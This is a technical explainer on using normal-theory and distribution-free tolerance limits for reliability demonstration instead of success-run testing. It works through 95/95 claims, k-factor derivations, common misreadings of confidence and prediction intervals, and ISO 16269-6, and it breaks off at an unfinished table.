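# Tolerance intervals on measured data as smaller-sample alternatives to pass/fail reliability testing

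## Pass/fail counts, measurements and the 95/95 claim

In reliability demonstration testing, a manufacturer tests a sample of a product to show that nearly all the units it makes will meet some requirement. For example, a glued joint must hold a given load, or the frame of an artificial heart valve must survive a given number of beats. The simplest method is to test some units and count the passes. If a measurement determines whether each unit passes, the manufacturer can instead compute a *statistical tolerance limit* from the measured values. This can support the same conclusion with far fewer units, provided the manufacturer knows enough about how the values vary. Smaller samples are useful because many of these tests destroy the unit and some run for months.

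### Why the claim carries two percentages

Engineers usually state the result as "95% confidence, 95% reliability", or 95/95 for short. Reliability, R, is the proportion of all units in the population, tested or untested, that meet the requirement. Nobody can know it exactly without testing every unit, and if the test is destructive, that would destroy them all. Confidence, C, is the long-run proportion of repeated samples for which the procedure's statement about the population is true.

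Neither number is much use alone. Someone who reports that "at least 95% of the joints are good" may have tested only three joints, and all three would pass one time in eight even if half the joints in the population were bad. A report of being "95% confident that the joints are reliable" omits the proportion of joints that are good.

95% confidence means that if fewer than 95% of a product's units are good, the test will pass the product at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a product that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on which products the firm submits for testing. If a firm submitted only bad designs, for example, the few that passed would all be bad.

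### The success-run test

*Attribute Reliability and the Success Run* (1997) defines a "success run" as a series of n independent tests without failure. A success-run test demands exactly that, and a single failure sinks it. The sample size follows from the multiplication rule of probability. Suppose the true reliability is exactly R. One unit drawn at random passes with probability R, two units both pass with probability R × R, and all n pass with probability R^n. For any population worse than R the chance is smaller still. The tester therefore needs an n large enough that

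R^n ≤ 1 − C.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(R), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R),

and the tester rounds up to a whole unit.

| Confidence / reliability | ln(1 − C) / ln(R) | Units, all of which must pass | Chance that a population exactly at R passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95/90 | 28.4 | 29 | 4.71% |
| 95/95 | 58.4 | 59 | 4.85% |
| 95/99 | 298.1 | 299 | 4.95% |

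The trade publication Process Excellence Network estimates the sample size for 95% confidence by dividing 3 by the tolerable failure rate. For a 1% failure rate this gives 300 units, one more than the exact answer. The shortcut works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(R) is close to −(1 − R) when R is close to 1. A failure rate five times lower therefore takes about five times as many units.

The formula is widely used. Quality Digest calls it one of the most common rationales for sample sizes in pass/fail testing, and the standards body ASTM (2009) maintains a standard, E2334, for samples with no nonconforming items. Part of the formula's appeal is that it requires few assumptions. The units must be drawn independently from a population that is large compared with the sample, but the derivation does not depend on how strength, or any other property, varies from unit to unit.

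Good products often fail this test, however. Falk and Meeker (2023), in *Attribute and Variables Demonstration Test Planning and Sample Size Determination*, distinguish the risk that an unreliable component passes from the risk that a reliable one fails. The formula controls only the first. In their example, a component with a true reliability of 99% passes the 29-unit test for 95/90 with probability 0.747. A plan that allows one failure needs 46 units for the same claim and passes that component with probability 0.922. At 95/95, a 99%-reliable product passes the 59-unit test, which allows no failures, only 55% of the time. Fifty-nine is the smallest number of units that can support the claim, and a manufacturer who wants a good chance of passing must either test more units and allow failures or have a product that is much better than 95% reliable.

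### What a pass leaves out

Pass/fail inspection is older than statistical quality control. Shewhart (1939), in *Statistical Method from the Viewpoint of Quality Control*, traces it to the gauges of nineteenth-century mass production. Manufacturers first tried to make interchangeable parts to exact dimensions and found this too costly. Around 1840 (Shewhart puts a question mark on the date) they began to use a "go" gauge, which a part had to fit, and around 1870 they added a "no-go" gauge, which it had to fail to fit. Workers could then sort parts without knowing their exact size, and no longer had to waste time on needless exactness.

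Pass/fail counts are less useful when the goal is to prove reliability from a sample. If a joint must hold 10 newtons (N), one that breaks at 10.1 N passes, and so does one that breaks at 18 N. Suppose 59 joints of one design all break between 10.1 and 11 N, and 59 joints of another all break between 17 and 20 N. Both results support the same 95/95 claim. Most engineers would worry about the first design and not the second, but they couldn't tell the two apart from the pass/fail counts alone.

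Quality engineers call pass/fail results *attribute data* and measurements on a continuous scale *variables data*. The *specification limit*, L, is the value that separates a pass from a fail. The designer or customer sets it in advance, so it does not depend on the sample.

Variables data do not always save units. Falk and Meeker warn that in fatigue testing the variables approach gives a fuller picture of reliability but requires more units. Their fictitious component needs 29 units for a 95/90 attribute test, while the two variables plans they compare use 30 and 40. More units are needed because the tester spreads them over several levels of strain to fit a curve of lifetime against strain, and a unit that survives to the end yields only a lower bound on its life. The saving applies to simpler tests, where every unit yields a full measurement under the one condition that matters.

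### The normal curve and the tolerance limit

Using a handful of measurements to make a claim about 95% of a population requires an assumption about the units nobody measured. The usual assumption is that the values follow a *normal distribution*, the symmetric bell curve fixed entirely by its mean μ and its standard deviation σ, which measures spread. A proportion R of a normal population lies below μ + z_Rσ, where the *quantile* z_R is 1.282 for 90%, 1.645 for 95% and 2.326 for 99%. Because the curve is symmetric, 95% of the population also lies above μ − 1.645σ. If μ and σ were known exactly, the reliability would follow from the *design margin*, (μ − L)/σ. A margin of 1.645 means 95% reliability, and a larger margin means higher reliability.

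In practice the manufacturer has only a sample. From it, the manufacturer can calculate a lower *tolerance limit*, using a method for which, in a proportion C of samples, at least a proportion R of the population lies above the limit. If a 95/95 lower tolerance limit is at or above L, the manufacturer can make the 95/95 claim.

The term "tolerance limit" is ambiguous in older documents. According to ISO's *Statistical interpretation of data* (2013), it was once a synonym for "specification limit", and the 1993 vocabulary standard still listed the two together; the 2006 revision kept only "specification limit" for the fixed value. Shewhart used "tolerance limits" sometimes for the numbers on a drawing and sometimes for an estimate of what a process can do.

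The tolerance interval depends heavily on the assumption that the data are normally distributed, and real data can depart from it even when they look well behaved. Shewhart reprinted the tensile strengths of 5,000 malleable iron bars, which form a neat single peak, and found that a normal curve fitted them rather poorly. The curve predicts 105 bars below 50,000 pounds per square inch, whereas the data contain 37. Here the error would have been on the safe side, because it made the iron look weaker than it was, but it could make other materials look stronger than they are.

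### Twenty bond strengths

Suppose a manufacturer bonds two parts of a medical device together, and the joint must hold at least 10 N, roughly the weight of a litre of water. An engineer pulls 20 joints until they break and records the force each time. The data are:

- lower specification limit L = 10 N
- sample size n = 20
- sample mean = 14.0 N
- sample standard deviation = 1.5 N

Suppose first that the engineer records only whether each joint held to 10 N, and that all 20 did. Twenty passes support a claim of 86% reliability with 95% confidence, because 0.86^20 is about 0.05. For 95% reliability, the confidence drops to 64%. Reaching 95/95 would require testing another 39 joints, all of which would have to pass.

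The measurements look much more encouraging. The sample mean is 4.0 N, or 2.67 sample standard deviations, above the limit. If the population were normal with exactly this mean and standard deviation, 99.6% of joints would hold 10 N, and 95% would hold more than 11.5 N. But the mean of 14.0 N and the standard deviation of 1.5 N are estimates, and another 20 joints would give different ones. The sample also provides little direct information about the weakest 5% of the population, since on average only one of the 20 joints comes from that group.

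If μ and σ were known, the engineer would need a margin of 1.645 standard deviations. Because both are estimated from 20 joints, the tolerance limit is the sample mean minus a larger multiple of the sample standard deviation, called the *k-factor*. If the k-factor is below 2.67, these 20 measurements can support the claim that would otherwise take 59 passes.

### From Shewhart's bowl to ISO 16269-6

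Shewhart, who worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, had shown that limits computed without such an allowance can take in far less of a population than intended. He drew samples of four from a bowl of numbered chips whose values followed a normal distribution. From each sample he computed a range of three estimated standard deviations on either side of the sample mean. With the true mean and standard deviation, such a range would take in 99.73% of the chips. One of his ranges took in only 12%, and the average over a thousand samples was also too low, at 93%. Shewhart concluded that there was "no royal small sample road" to good limits, and that an engineer would want at least 100 measurements and more likely 1,000.

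That verdict doesn't rule out every claim from 20 joints. Shewhart wanted limits close to the true ones, because limits set too wide waste material. Someone who only has to show that a joint is strong enough can accept a tolerance limit well below the true 5% point, as long as the limit is seldom above that point. A small sample makes the limit pessimistic, but if the product has strength to spare, even a pessimistic limit can exceed the required strength.

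Shewhart also had a practical reason to want a guarantee. He pointed out that when inspection destroys the part, an engineer can judge the untested parts only from knowledge of how quality varies. The Princeton statistician Samuel Wilks had met Shewhart in the early 1930s, and according to Mosteller (1968), in *Wilks, S. S.*, Shewhart had asked for ways to make guarantees about mass-produced lots. Wilks's answer, in 1941, was to attach a probability to the statement about the population. In Mosteller's example, the smallest and largest of ten measurements enclose at least 80% of the population with probability 0.62, for any continuous distribution. Because the method assumes so little about the distribution, a 95/95 lower limit takes 59 measurements, the same number as the success run. Wilks's method is still a standard benchmark, and *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals*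 (2026) compares a newer technique with it.

Wilks also worked out limits for normal populations from the sample mean and standard deviation, and compared the efficiency of the two approaches (*Wilks, Samuel Stanley*, Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, 2008). *Tolerance Limits for a Normal Distribution* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1946) gave a good approximation for two-sided limits that was practical to calculate by hand because it needed only tables of the normal and chi-squared distributions.

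ISO 16269-6, the current international standard, covers both lines of work, with one procedure for normal populations and another for any continuous distribution. In its first worked example, testers drew 12 bobbins of cotton yarn from a batch of 12,000 and measured the load at which the yarn broke. The mean was 252.0 centinewtons and the lowest value was 210.4. Earlier information about the yarn made it reasonable to assume normality, and on that assumption the 95/95 lower limit is 154.7 centinewtons. The 12 measurements therefore support a 95/95 claim for any specification limit up to 154.7, which is far below the lowest measured value. ISO adds that 12 is well short of the sample size it recommends elsewhere, and that the stated confidence holds only if the population really is normal. Without that assumption, the standard requires 59 bobbins for a 95/95 lower limit.

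## Tolerance, confidence and prediction intervals compared

An engineer who enters the 20 bond strengths into a statistics package can get three different "95% lower bounds" from it: 13.4 N, 11.3 N and 10.4 N. All three are correct, but they are bounds on different things:

- A *confidence interval* bounds a fixed but unknown property of the population, most often its mean.
- A *prediction interval* bounds one or more future observations, such as the strength of the next joint.
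- A *tolerance interval* bounds a stated proportion of the population, such as 95% of all joints.

A 95/95 claim is about a proportion, so it requires a tolerance interval. People often use a confidence or prediction interval instead. Luko and Brown (2024), two aerospace statisticians writing in ASTM's magazine, call statistical intervals "a topic that is not generally well understood".

### Three bounds from twenty joints

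Each bound is the sample mean minus some multiple of the sample standard deviation, s. For the population mean, the lower bound is

mean − t × s/√n = 14.0 − 1.729 × 1.5/√20 = 13.4 N.

Here t is the 95% point of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. It replaces the normal curve's 1.645 and is a little larger because s is only an estimate.

The bound for the next joint has to allow for two sources of error. The joint itself varies around the population mean with variance σ², and the sample mean misses the population mean with variance σ²/n. Francq, Lin and Hoyer (2019), in *Confidence, prediction, and tolerance in linear mixed models*, add the two to get σ²(1 + 1/n), which leads to

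mean − t × s × √(1 + 1/n) = 14.0 − 1.729 × 1.5 × 1.025 = 11.3 N.

That bound covers only one joint. To get a 95% bound that holds for all of the next ten joints at once, the engineer can allow each joint a 0.5% chance of falling below it. This method is simple and slightly cautious, and it lowers the bound to 9.6 N.

For 95% of all joints with 95% confidence, the k-factor for a sample of 20 is 2.396, and the tolerance limit is

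mean − k × s = 14.0 − 2.396 × 1.5 = 10.4 N.

The joints have to hold 10 N, so the 20 measurements do support the 95/95 claim, provided that bond strength is normally distributed.

Suppose the customer had asked for 11 N instead. The bound for the mean is well above 11 N and the bound for the next joint is 0.3 N above it, so an engineer who used either would pass the design. The tolerance limit, however, is 0.6 N below 11 N. The joints may still be good enough, since 97.7% of them would hold 11 N if the sample mean and standard deviation were exactly right, but 20 joints are too few to show it. At 11 N, the data support 95% reliability with only about 80% confidence, or about 91% reliability with 95% confidence.

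Testing more joints affects each bound differently. The table gives the three bounds in newtons for smaller and larger samples with the same mean and standard deviation.

| Joints tested | Bound for the mean | Bound for the next joint | Bound for 95% of joints (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.6 | 10.5 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 13.4 | 11.3 | 10.4 |
| 100 | 13.8 | 11.5 | 11.1 |
| 1,000 | 13.9 | 11.5 | 11.4 |
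| No limit | 14.0 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

As the sample grows, the confidence bound approaches the mean, because more data leaves less uncertainty about the mean. The prediction bound and the tolerance limit approach 11.5 N, the strength that 95% of joints exceed. They stay below the mean however many joints are tested, because joints vary in strength.

### The tolerance limit as a confidence limit on a quantile

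A one-sided tolerance limit is a confidence limit for a percentile of the population rather than for its mean. Let q be the population's 5th percentile, the strength that 95% of joints exceed. At least 95% of joints are stronger than a value T exactly when T is at or below q. A method that produces a 95/95 lower tolerance limit therefore gives a value at or below q in 95% of samples, which is the definition of a 95% lower confidence limit for q. Some reports call this same limit a "95% lower confidence bound on the 5th percentile".

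A two-sided tolerance interval can contain 95% of the population without containing the middle 95%. It might leave out 1% at the bottom and 4% at the top. Liu, Bretz and Cortina-Borja (2020) give an example in *Reference range* with 210 blood glucose measurements. Their two-sided 95/95 tolerance interval runs from 4.43 to 6.19 millimoles per litre, but the confidence that it contains the middle 95% of people is only 86%. Raising that confidence to 95% takes an equal-tailed tolerance interval, which is slightly wider, from 4.40 to 6.22. A manufacturer who must limit the failures at each end separately needs an equal-tailed interval.

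### Why the prediction bound is right only on average

The 95% level of a prediction bound accounts for random variation in both the sample and the next unit. If many engineers each pulled 20 joints, calculated a prediction bound and then pulled one more joint, about 95% of the extra joints would be stronger than their own engineer's bound. Some engineers would draw strong samples and set the bound too high, so that perhaps only 90% of the population exceeds it, and others would set it too low, but the average over all the engineers would be 95%.

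Lizotte and Tahmasebi (2018), in *On Prediction and Tolerance Intervals for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, give an extreme example of two valid 95% prediction methods. One produces intervals that always contain exactly 95% of the population. The other produces intervals that contain the whole population half the time and 90% of it the other half. Either is acceptable for someone who makes a new prediction from new data every day. But a manufacturer who tests once and then ships a million units based on one bound needs to know how likely that bound is to cover too little of the population.

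In about 39% of samples of 20 from a normal population, less than 95% of the population lies above the one-sided prediction bound. As a tolerance limit for 95% of joints, 11.3 N therefore has only about 61% confidence. Liu and colleagues simulated the two-sided interval a million times at each of several sample sizes. It contained less than 95% of the population in 38.5% of samples of 20 and 45.9% of samples of 150. This share approaches one half as the sample size grows, because the ends of the interval cluster around the true quantiles and are about as likely to fall inside them as outside.

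Liu and colleagues conclude that laboratories should stop using prediction intervals as reference ranges, the ranges against which doctors compare a patient's blood test. The principle is sound, but the error is small with large samples. With 150 measurements, the proportion inside the prediction interval typically differs from 95% by little more than one percentage point. In the glucose example, the prediction interval, 4.49 to 6.12, differs from the tolerance interval by less than 0.1 at either end. With 20 joints, however, the two bounds differ by 0.9 N, enough to decide whether the design passes.

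Some statisticians also call the prediction interval a tolerance interval, which adds to the confusion. Francq and colleagues list two types of tolerance interval. The *β-expectation* tolerance interval, or type I, contains a proportion β of the population on average over samples. The *β-γ content* tolerance interval, or type II, contains at least a proportion β with confidence γ, and is the type used for a 95/95 claim. The tutorial *To tolerate or to agree* notes that the β-expectation interval has the same formula as the prediction interval for one observation, although the definitions differ. The formulas coincide because the chance that the next unit falls inside an interval equals the proportion of the population inside it, so the two have the same average. A supplier could therefore correctly call 11.3 N the "95% tolerance limit" of these joints, and a customer who needed 11 N could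 mistake it for a 95/95 result.

### Documented misreadings

The most common mistake is to read a confidence interval for the mean as a range for individuals. *You might want a tolerance interval*, a short online explainer, describes a presentation of traffic data that gave a trip as 44 ± 9 minutes. The ± 9 was a 95% confidence interval for the average trip, but the presentation implied that a trip tomorrow had a 95% chance of taking between 35 and 53 minutes. The explainer also mentions a 1960 statistics manual from the US Naval Ordnance Test Station, which warns against confusing an interval for where the average bomb falls with a bound on where 99% of bombs fall.

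Official guidance can also blur the distinction. Measurement laboratories around the world follow the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), which calls for "coverage intervals". Stoudt, Pintar and Possolo (2021) found in *Coverage Intervals* that the GUM's formula for repeated measurements is the ordinary confidence interval for a mean. They found that its text, however, describes an interval that should contain "a large fraction of the distribution of values", which is closer to a tolerance interval.

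One comparison of the intervals uses 16 measurements of the iron content of an ore powder that the US standards institute NIST sells as a reference material. The 95% coverage interval runs from 66.85% to 67.35% iron and contains only seven of the measurements. The prediction interval (66.07% to 68.14%) and the tolerance interval for 90% of units with 95% confidence (65.95% to 68.25%) each contain 15. The narrow coverage interval is still useful here because the analysis detected no difference between bottles, so a laboratory that wants the true iron content has good reason to care about the mean. It would be the wrong interval for a product whose units really differ.

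Experiments show that the choice of interval changes what readers believe. In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) showed some participants a treatment's results with 95% confidence intervals and others the same results with 95% prediction intervals. Those who saw confidence intervals overestimated the effect and were willing to pay more for the treatment. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues ran three randomized experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty, who also overestimated effects when a chart showed only the uncertainty of the estimate. Charts that also showed the variation between individuals made their judgments more accurate.

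Another mistake is to treat the sample estimates as exact. For the joints, this gives a limit of 11.5 N, but limits calculated this way are low enough in slightly less than half of all samples of 20. The shortcut is common in machine learning, where analysts put a band of a set number of standard errors around a fitted curve and expect it to contain, say, 95% of new observations. Ghasemi Hamed and Ebadi Kivaj (2016), in *Reliable Prediction Intervals for Local Linear Regression*, tried this on 4,000 simulated models, each fitted to 1,000 data points. Only 20 of the bands contained at least the intended share of new observations. Sampling error alone would not produce so few. The fitted curves were also biased, which the shortcut ignores.

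### Runs of a learning algorithm

The same confusion arises when researchers report how well an AI system performs. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The same algorithm produces a different agent each time it runs, because the agent's starting values and experiences depend on random numbers. Researchers usually report the mean score over several runs, with a confidence interval as the error bar. This interval narrows as they add runs, even when scores vary widely between agents, and it doesn't show how badly the worst agents perform.

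*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) proposes tolerance intervals for describing the variation between runs. The paper reports 50 runs of DQN, a widely used algorithm, on a simulated task in which a car must climb a hill. The confidence interval for the mean was narrow, but the tolerance interval for 90% of agents was much wider. In a larger set of 1,000 runs, the mean score of about −425 did not describe a typical agent, since most agents scored around −450 and a minority around −250.

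On another task, about 5% of DQN runs failed badly. Ten runs have a 60% chance of including none of these failures, and in the example Patterson and colleagues show, all ten runs went well. Several standard confidence intervals computed from those runs did not contain even the true mean. A tolerance interval would not necessarily have covered the failures either, because an interval that need only contain 90% of agents can leave out the 5% that fail. A researcher worried about rare failures has to specify a higher proportion, which takes more runs. Normal-theory limits need fewer runs but would be a poor choice here, since scores with a separate cluster of failures are far from normal. Patterson and colleagues note that researchers commonly default to distribution-free tolerance intervals.

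### Wording a reliability claim

A sound report of the bond test could read: "With 95% confidence, at least 95% of joints made by this process hold 10 N or more. This is based on a random sample of 20 joints and assumes that bond strength is normally distributed." This wording includes the population, the requirement, both percentages and the assumption that the small sample depends on. A reviewer can first check whether a report gives both percentages. If it gives only one, the reported limit may be a confidence bound for the mean, a prediction bound or an expectation-type tolerance limit.

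| Faulty wording | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "We are 95% confident that the joints hold 13.4 N." | This is a bound for the mean. If the sample estimates were exact, about 35% of joints would be weaker. |
| "95% of joints hold at least 11.3 N." | This is a prediction bound, and about 39% of samples give one that is too high for the statement to be true. |
| "The 95% tolerance limit is 10.4 N." | It leaves out either the proportion or the confidence, so the reader can't tell which type of limit it is. |
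| "There is a 95% probability that at least 95% of joints hold 10.4 N." | Confidence is not the probability that this one result is true. |
| "The next joint has a 95% × 95% = 90% chance of holding 10.4 N." | Multiplying the percentages gives only a minimum, and only as an average over samples. |

The 90% in the last row is a minimum because at least 95% of samples give a limit that at least 95% of joints exceed, whatever happens in the remaining samples. With 20 measurements from a normal population, the next joint exceeds the tolerance limit about 98% of the time.

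## Computing a tolerance limit for normal data

The k-factor of 2.396 used to compute the bonded joints' 95/95 limit of 10.4 N depends only on the sample size, the reliability and the confidence. It therefore applies to any such 95/95 limit computed from 20 normally distributed measurements, whether they are in newtons or litres.

### Deriving the one-sided factor

Write x̄ for the sample mean and s for the sample standard deviation. In a normal population, a proportion R of the units lies above μ − z_R·σ. The engineer needs a factor k that puts the limit x̄ − k·s at or below that point in a proportion C of samples:

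P(x̄ − k·s ≤ μ − z_R·σ) = C.

Moving terms across the inequality gives

x̄ − μ + z_R·σ ≤ k·s,

and dividing both sides by σ/√n gives

Z + √n·z_R ≤ k·√n·(s/σ), where Z = √n·(x̄ − μ)/σ.

Z is the error in the sample mean, measured in standard errors, and it follows the standard normal distribution. The quantity (n − 1)s²/σ² follows the *chi-squared distribution* with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of the sum of n − 1 squared, independent standard normal variables. Neither distribution depends on μ or σ, so the engineer doesn't need to know them. Dividing by s/σ puts everything random on the left:

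(Z + √n·z_R) / (s/σ) ≤ k·√n.

The left side follows a *noncentral t distribution*. In general, this is the distribution of (Z + δ)/√(V/ν), where Z is standard normal, V is an independent chi-squared variable with ν degrees of freedom, and δ is a constant called the noncentrality parameter. If δ is zero, it is the ordinary Student's t distribution. Here ν is n − 1 and δ is √n·z_R. The inequality holds with probability C when k·√n equals the C quantile of this distribution, so

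k = t(n − 1; C; √n·z_R) / √n.

For 20 joints at 95/95, δ is 4.472 × 1.645 = 7.356. The 95% quantile of the noncentral t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom and this δ is 10.715, and dividing by 4.472 gives k = 2.396. Because the normal curve is symmetric, the same k gives an upper limit, x̄ + k·s.

The formula also reproduces the 13.4 N bound for the mean. Half of a normal population lies above its mean, so R is 50% and z_R is zero. Then k is the ordinary t value divided by √n, or 1.729/4.472 = 0.387.

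The derivation relies on normality in three places. Normality puts the weakest 5% of joints below μ − 1.645σ, gives s² its chi-squared distribution, and makes x̄ and s independent, which is true only of normal populations.

### Why k is larger than 1.645

For 20 joints, k is 0.751 larger than 1.645, the value that would be enough if μ and σ were known. Most of the increase comes from estimating the standard deviation.

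If the engineer knew σ but not μ, only Z would be random, and the factor would be z_R + z_C/√n, where z_C is the normal quantile for the confidence level. For known μ and unknown σ, ISO derives the factor z_R·√((n − 1)/χ²), where χ² is the 1 − C quantile of the chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The set of statistical tables that begins with Iowa State University's *Table A.1 Standard Normal Cumulative Probabilities* (2015) gives this quantile as 10.117 for 19 degrees of freedom and 95% confidence.

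| What the engineer must estimate from 20 joints | k at 95/95 | Increase over 1.645 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.645 | – |
| The mean only | 2.013 | 0.368 |
| The standard deviation only | 2.254 | 0.609 |
| Both | 2.396 | 0.751 |

A sample of 20 estimates the spread of a population poorly. In 5% of such samples, s is less than 73% of σ. The observed s of 1.5 N therefore gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 2.06 N on σ. The formula multiplies any error in s by k, so about three-quarters of the sample-to-sample variance of the 95/95 limit comes from s and only a quarter from the mean. For 99% reliability, k is larger, and so is the share that comes from s.

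### The bond test at 95/95 and 95/99

The table gives the one-sided factor for 95% confidence. The values for up to 30 units match Iowa State University's, and the last rows come from the formula.

| Units measured | k for 95% reliability (95/95) | k for 99% reliability (95/99) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.203 | 5.741 |
| 10 | 2.911 | 3.981 |
| 15 | 2.566 | 3.520 |
| 20 | 2.396 | 3.295 |
| 30 | 2.220 | 3.064 |
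| 50 | 2.065 | 2.862 |
| 100 | 1.927 | 2.684 |
| No limit | 1.645 | 2.326 |

Extra units help most when the sample is very small. Going from 5 to 10 units lowers the 95/95 factor by 1.29, while going from 50 to 100 lowers it by 0.14.

The joints' margin of 2.667 sample standard deviations is enough for 95/95 but less than the 3.295 needed for 95/99. The 95/99 tolerance limit is 14.0 − 3.295 × 1.5 = 9.05 N, almost a newton below the required 10 N.

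The obstacle is again the sample size, since the best estimate of the reliability is still 99.6%. With the same mean and standard deviation, the engineer would need about 110 joints for a 95/99 claim, compared with 299 for a success run. For a 95/95 claim, 14 joints with these figures would have been enough. However, the engineer cannot count on getting this mean and standard deviation, so the choice of sample size has to account for the chance of passing.

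### The highest reliability the data support

"Passes 95/95 and fails 95/99" is a coarse result. The engineer can get a more precise one by fixing the confidence at 95%, setting k to the observed 2.667 and solving for R.

The calculation reverses the derivation. Multiplying 2.667 by √20 gives 11.93. Software then finds that 11.93 is the 95% quantile of the noncentral t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom when the noncentrality parameter δ is about 8.28. Dividing δ by √20 gives z_R = 1.85, and 96.8% of a normal population lies above μ − 1.85σ. The data therefore support 96.8% reliability with 95% confidence.

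An engineer with only a printed table can interpolate, but should do so between the normal quantiles rather than the percentages. The observed 2.667 is 30% of the way from 2.396, the factor for 95%, to 3.295, the factor for 99%. Going 30% of the way between the corresponding normal quantiles, 1.645 and 2.326, gives 1.85, which again means 96.8%. Interpolating between the percentages gives 96.2%, which is too low.

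The engineer can calculate the 96.8% from the test data instead of choosing it beforehand, because it is a 95% lower confidence limit for the reliability. Limits calculated this way exceed the true reliability in only 5% of samples. The engineer should fix the confidence level before the test, however. Otherwise, someone could solve for C instead of R and report that the same 20 joints support 99% reliability, without mentioning that the confidence is about 73%.

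### Requirements with two specification limits

Many measurements can be either too high or too low. Young (2017), in *Normal Tolerance Interval Procedures in the tolerance Package*, uses the example of a machine that fills one-litre milk containers. Twenty containers held a mean of x̄ = 1.0036 litres, with a standard deviation of s = 0.0221 litres. The two-sided tolerance interval is x̄ ± k·s, where k differs from the value used for a one-sided limit.

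Finding k is harder than in the one-sided case, because an error in the mean costs coverage at one end and gains a little at the other. Let e be that error in population standard deviations, (x̄ − μ)/σ, and let Φ(x) be the proportion of a standard normal population below x. An interval that extends r population standard deviations on either side of x̄ contains a proportion Φ(e + r) − Φ(e − r) of the population. Call the value of r that makes this equal to R the required half-width, r(e). For 95% it is 1.960 if the sample mean is exactly right, and 2.008 if the mean is off by one standard error in a sample of 20. The interval is wide enough if k·s is at least r(e)·σ. The exact condition for k is therefore

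average over e of P(V ≥ (n − 1)·r(e)²/k²) = C,

where V is chi-squared with n − 1 degrees of freedom and e is normal with mean 0 and variance 1/n. No formula gives k directly, so software evaluates the average numerically and adjusts k until the two sides agree. For 20 units at 95/95, the answer is 2.760.

An approximation that Howe published in 1969 avoids the search. It replaces r(e) by a typical value, z·√(1 + 1/n), where z is the (1 + R)/2 quantile of the normal distribution:

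k ≈ z·√(1 + 1/n)·√((n − 1)/χ²).

For 20 units at 95/95, this gives 1.960 × 1.025 × 1.370 = 2.752. *Tolerance Intervals*, from the documentation for the statistics package NCSS, includes a further correction factor that raises the result to 2.763. The exact value lies between the two, and for a standard deviation of 1.5 N the differences are about 0.01 N.

An equal-tailed interval controls each end separately, which neither the exact factor nor Howe's does. Its factor must ensure, with confidence C, that at most (1 − R)/2 of the population lies below the lower limit and, simultaneously, at most (1 − R)/2 lies above the upper limit. Young credits the method to Owen (1964). The table compares the three factors for 20 units and gives the limits for the milk at 95% confidence and 90% reliability.

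| What the claim covers | k at 95/90 | Limits for the milk, litres | k at 95/95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proportion above one lower limit | 1.926 | 0.961 | 2.396 |
| The proportion between two limits | 2.319 | 0.952 to 1.055 | 2.760 |
| The proportion beyond each of two limits | 2.555 | 0.947 to 1.061 | 2.98 |

The right interval depends on how the requirement is worded. Suppose the dairy's specification limits were 0.95 and 1.06 litres. If at least 90% of containers must fall between them, the ordinary two-sided interval is appropriate, and the machine passes. If no more than 5% may be underfilled and no more than 5% overfilled, the dairy needs the equal-tailed interval, and the machine fails. Using the ordinary interval for this stricter requirement would mean claiming a limit on underfilled containers that the data do not support. Controlling underfilling and overfilling separately matters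 most when their consequences differ, such as when underfilling breaks the law and overfilling only wastes milk.

If a program has no equal-tailed option, the analyst can combine two one-sided limits. According to Minitab's *Methods and formulas for Tolerance Intervals (Normal Distribution)*, a lower and an upper limit, each with confidence (1 + C)/2 and reliability (1 + R)/2, form an approximate, generally conservative two-sided interval. A 95/95 claim therefore uses two 97.5/97.5 limits. With 20 units, the factor is about 3.02, slightly more than the equal-tailed 2.98, and the pair also controls the proportion of the population in each tail.

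A second limit makes the test harder to pass even if no unit could ever reach that limit. If the drawing for the bonded joints had also specified a maximum strength of 100 N, the two-sided 95/95 interval would start at 14.0 − 2.760 × 1.5 = 9.86 N, and joints that pass the one-sided test would fail. If only one of the limits is relevant, the engineer should choose the one-sided factor before seeing the data.

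### When the standard deviation is known

Manufacturers sometimes have years of data on how much a process varies, even though its mean shifts from batch to batch. If σ is known, the one-sided limit is x̄ − k·σ with the smaller factor k = z_R + z_C/√n.

The 2005 edition of ISO 16269-6 calculates the limit for the 12 bobbins of yarn with σ unknown and with σ known. If earlier deliveries have established a standard deviation of 33.15 centinewtons, the factor falls from 2.737 to 2.120 and the 95/95 limit rises from 154.7 to 181.7. About three-quarters of this gain comes from the smaller factor, and the rest comes from using a standard deviation lower than the sample's 35.5. ISO calls the difference a "penalty" for not knowing σ, but still advises treating σ as unknown, because nobody can be quite sure that 33.15 is correct.

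That advice is sensible, because the method does not protect against a wrong σ. If the engineer assumes 1.5 N for the joints and the true value is 1.8 N, the probability that the "95%" limit is low enough is only about 56%. Old figures for σ are least reliable for a new design or a changed process, which is also when manufacturers most often have to demonstrate reliability. For the joints, knowing σ would bring only a modest improvement. A known σ of 1.5 N would raise the 95/95 limit from 10.4 to 10.98 N, and the 95/99 limit would still be just under 10 N.

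A Bayesian analysis can use past data without treating σ as known exactly. The analyst expresses earlier knowledge of the mean and variance as a *prior* probability distribution and updates it with the sample. For the milk, Young uses a prior centred on a mean of 1.000 litres and a variance of 0.001, and gives it the same weight as 20 observations. With this prior, the lower limit for 90% of containers falls from 0.961 to 0.955 litres, because the prior variance is about twice the sample variance.

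With one standard "non-informative" prior, the Bayesian limits are identical to the ordinary ones. An analyst who accepts that prior can say there is a 95% probability that at least 95% of joints hold 10.4 N, which the ordinary method does not justify saying.

### ISO 16269-6 and software

The current edition of the standard is the second, ISO (2014). ISO's summary uses the number 16269-6:2013, so citations with either year refer to the same document. ISO closed its latest periodic review on 3 September 2024, and in June 2026 the catalogue still listed the standard at that stage, with no successor. ISO has published no amendments or corrections to it.

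| Situation | What ISO 16269-6:2014 provides |
|---|---|
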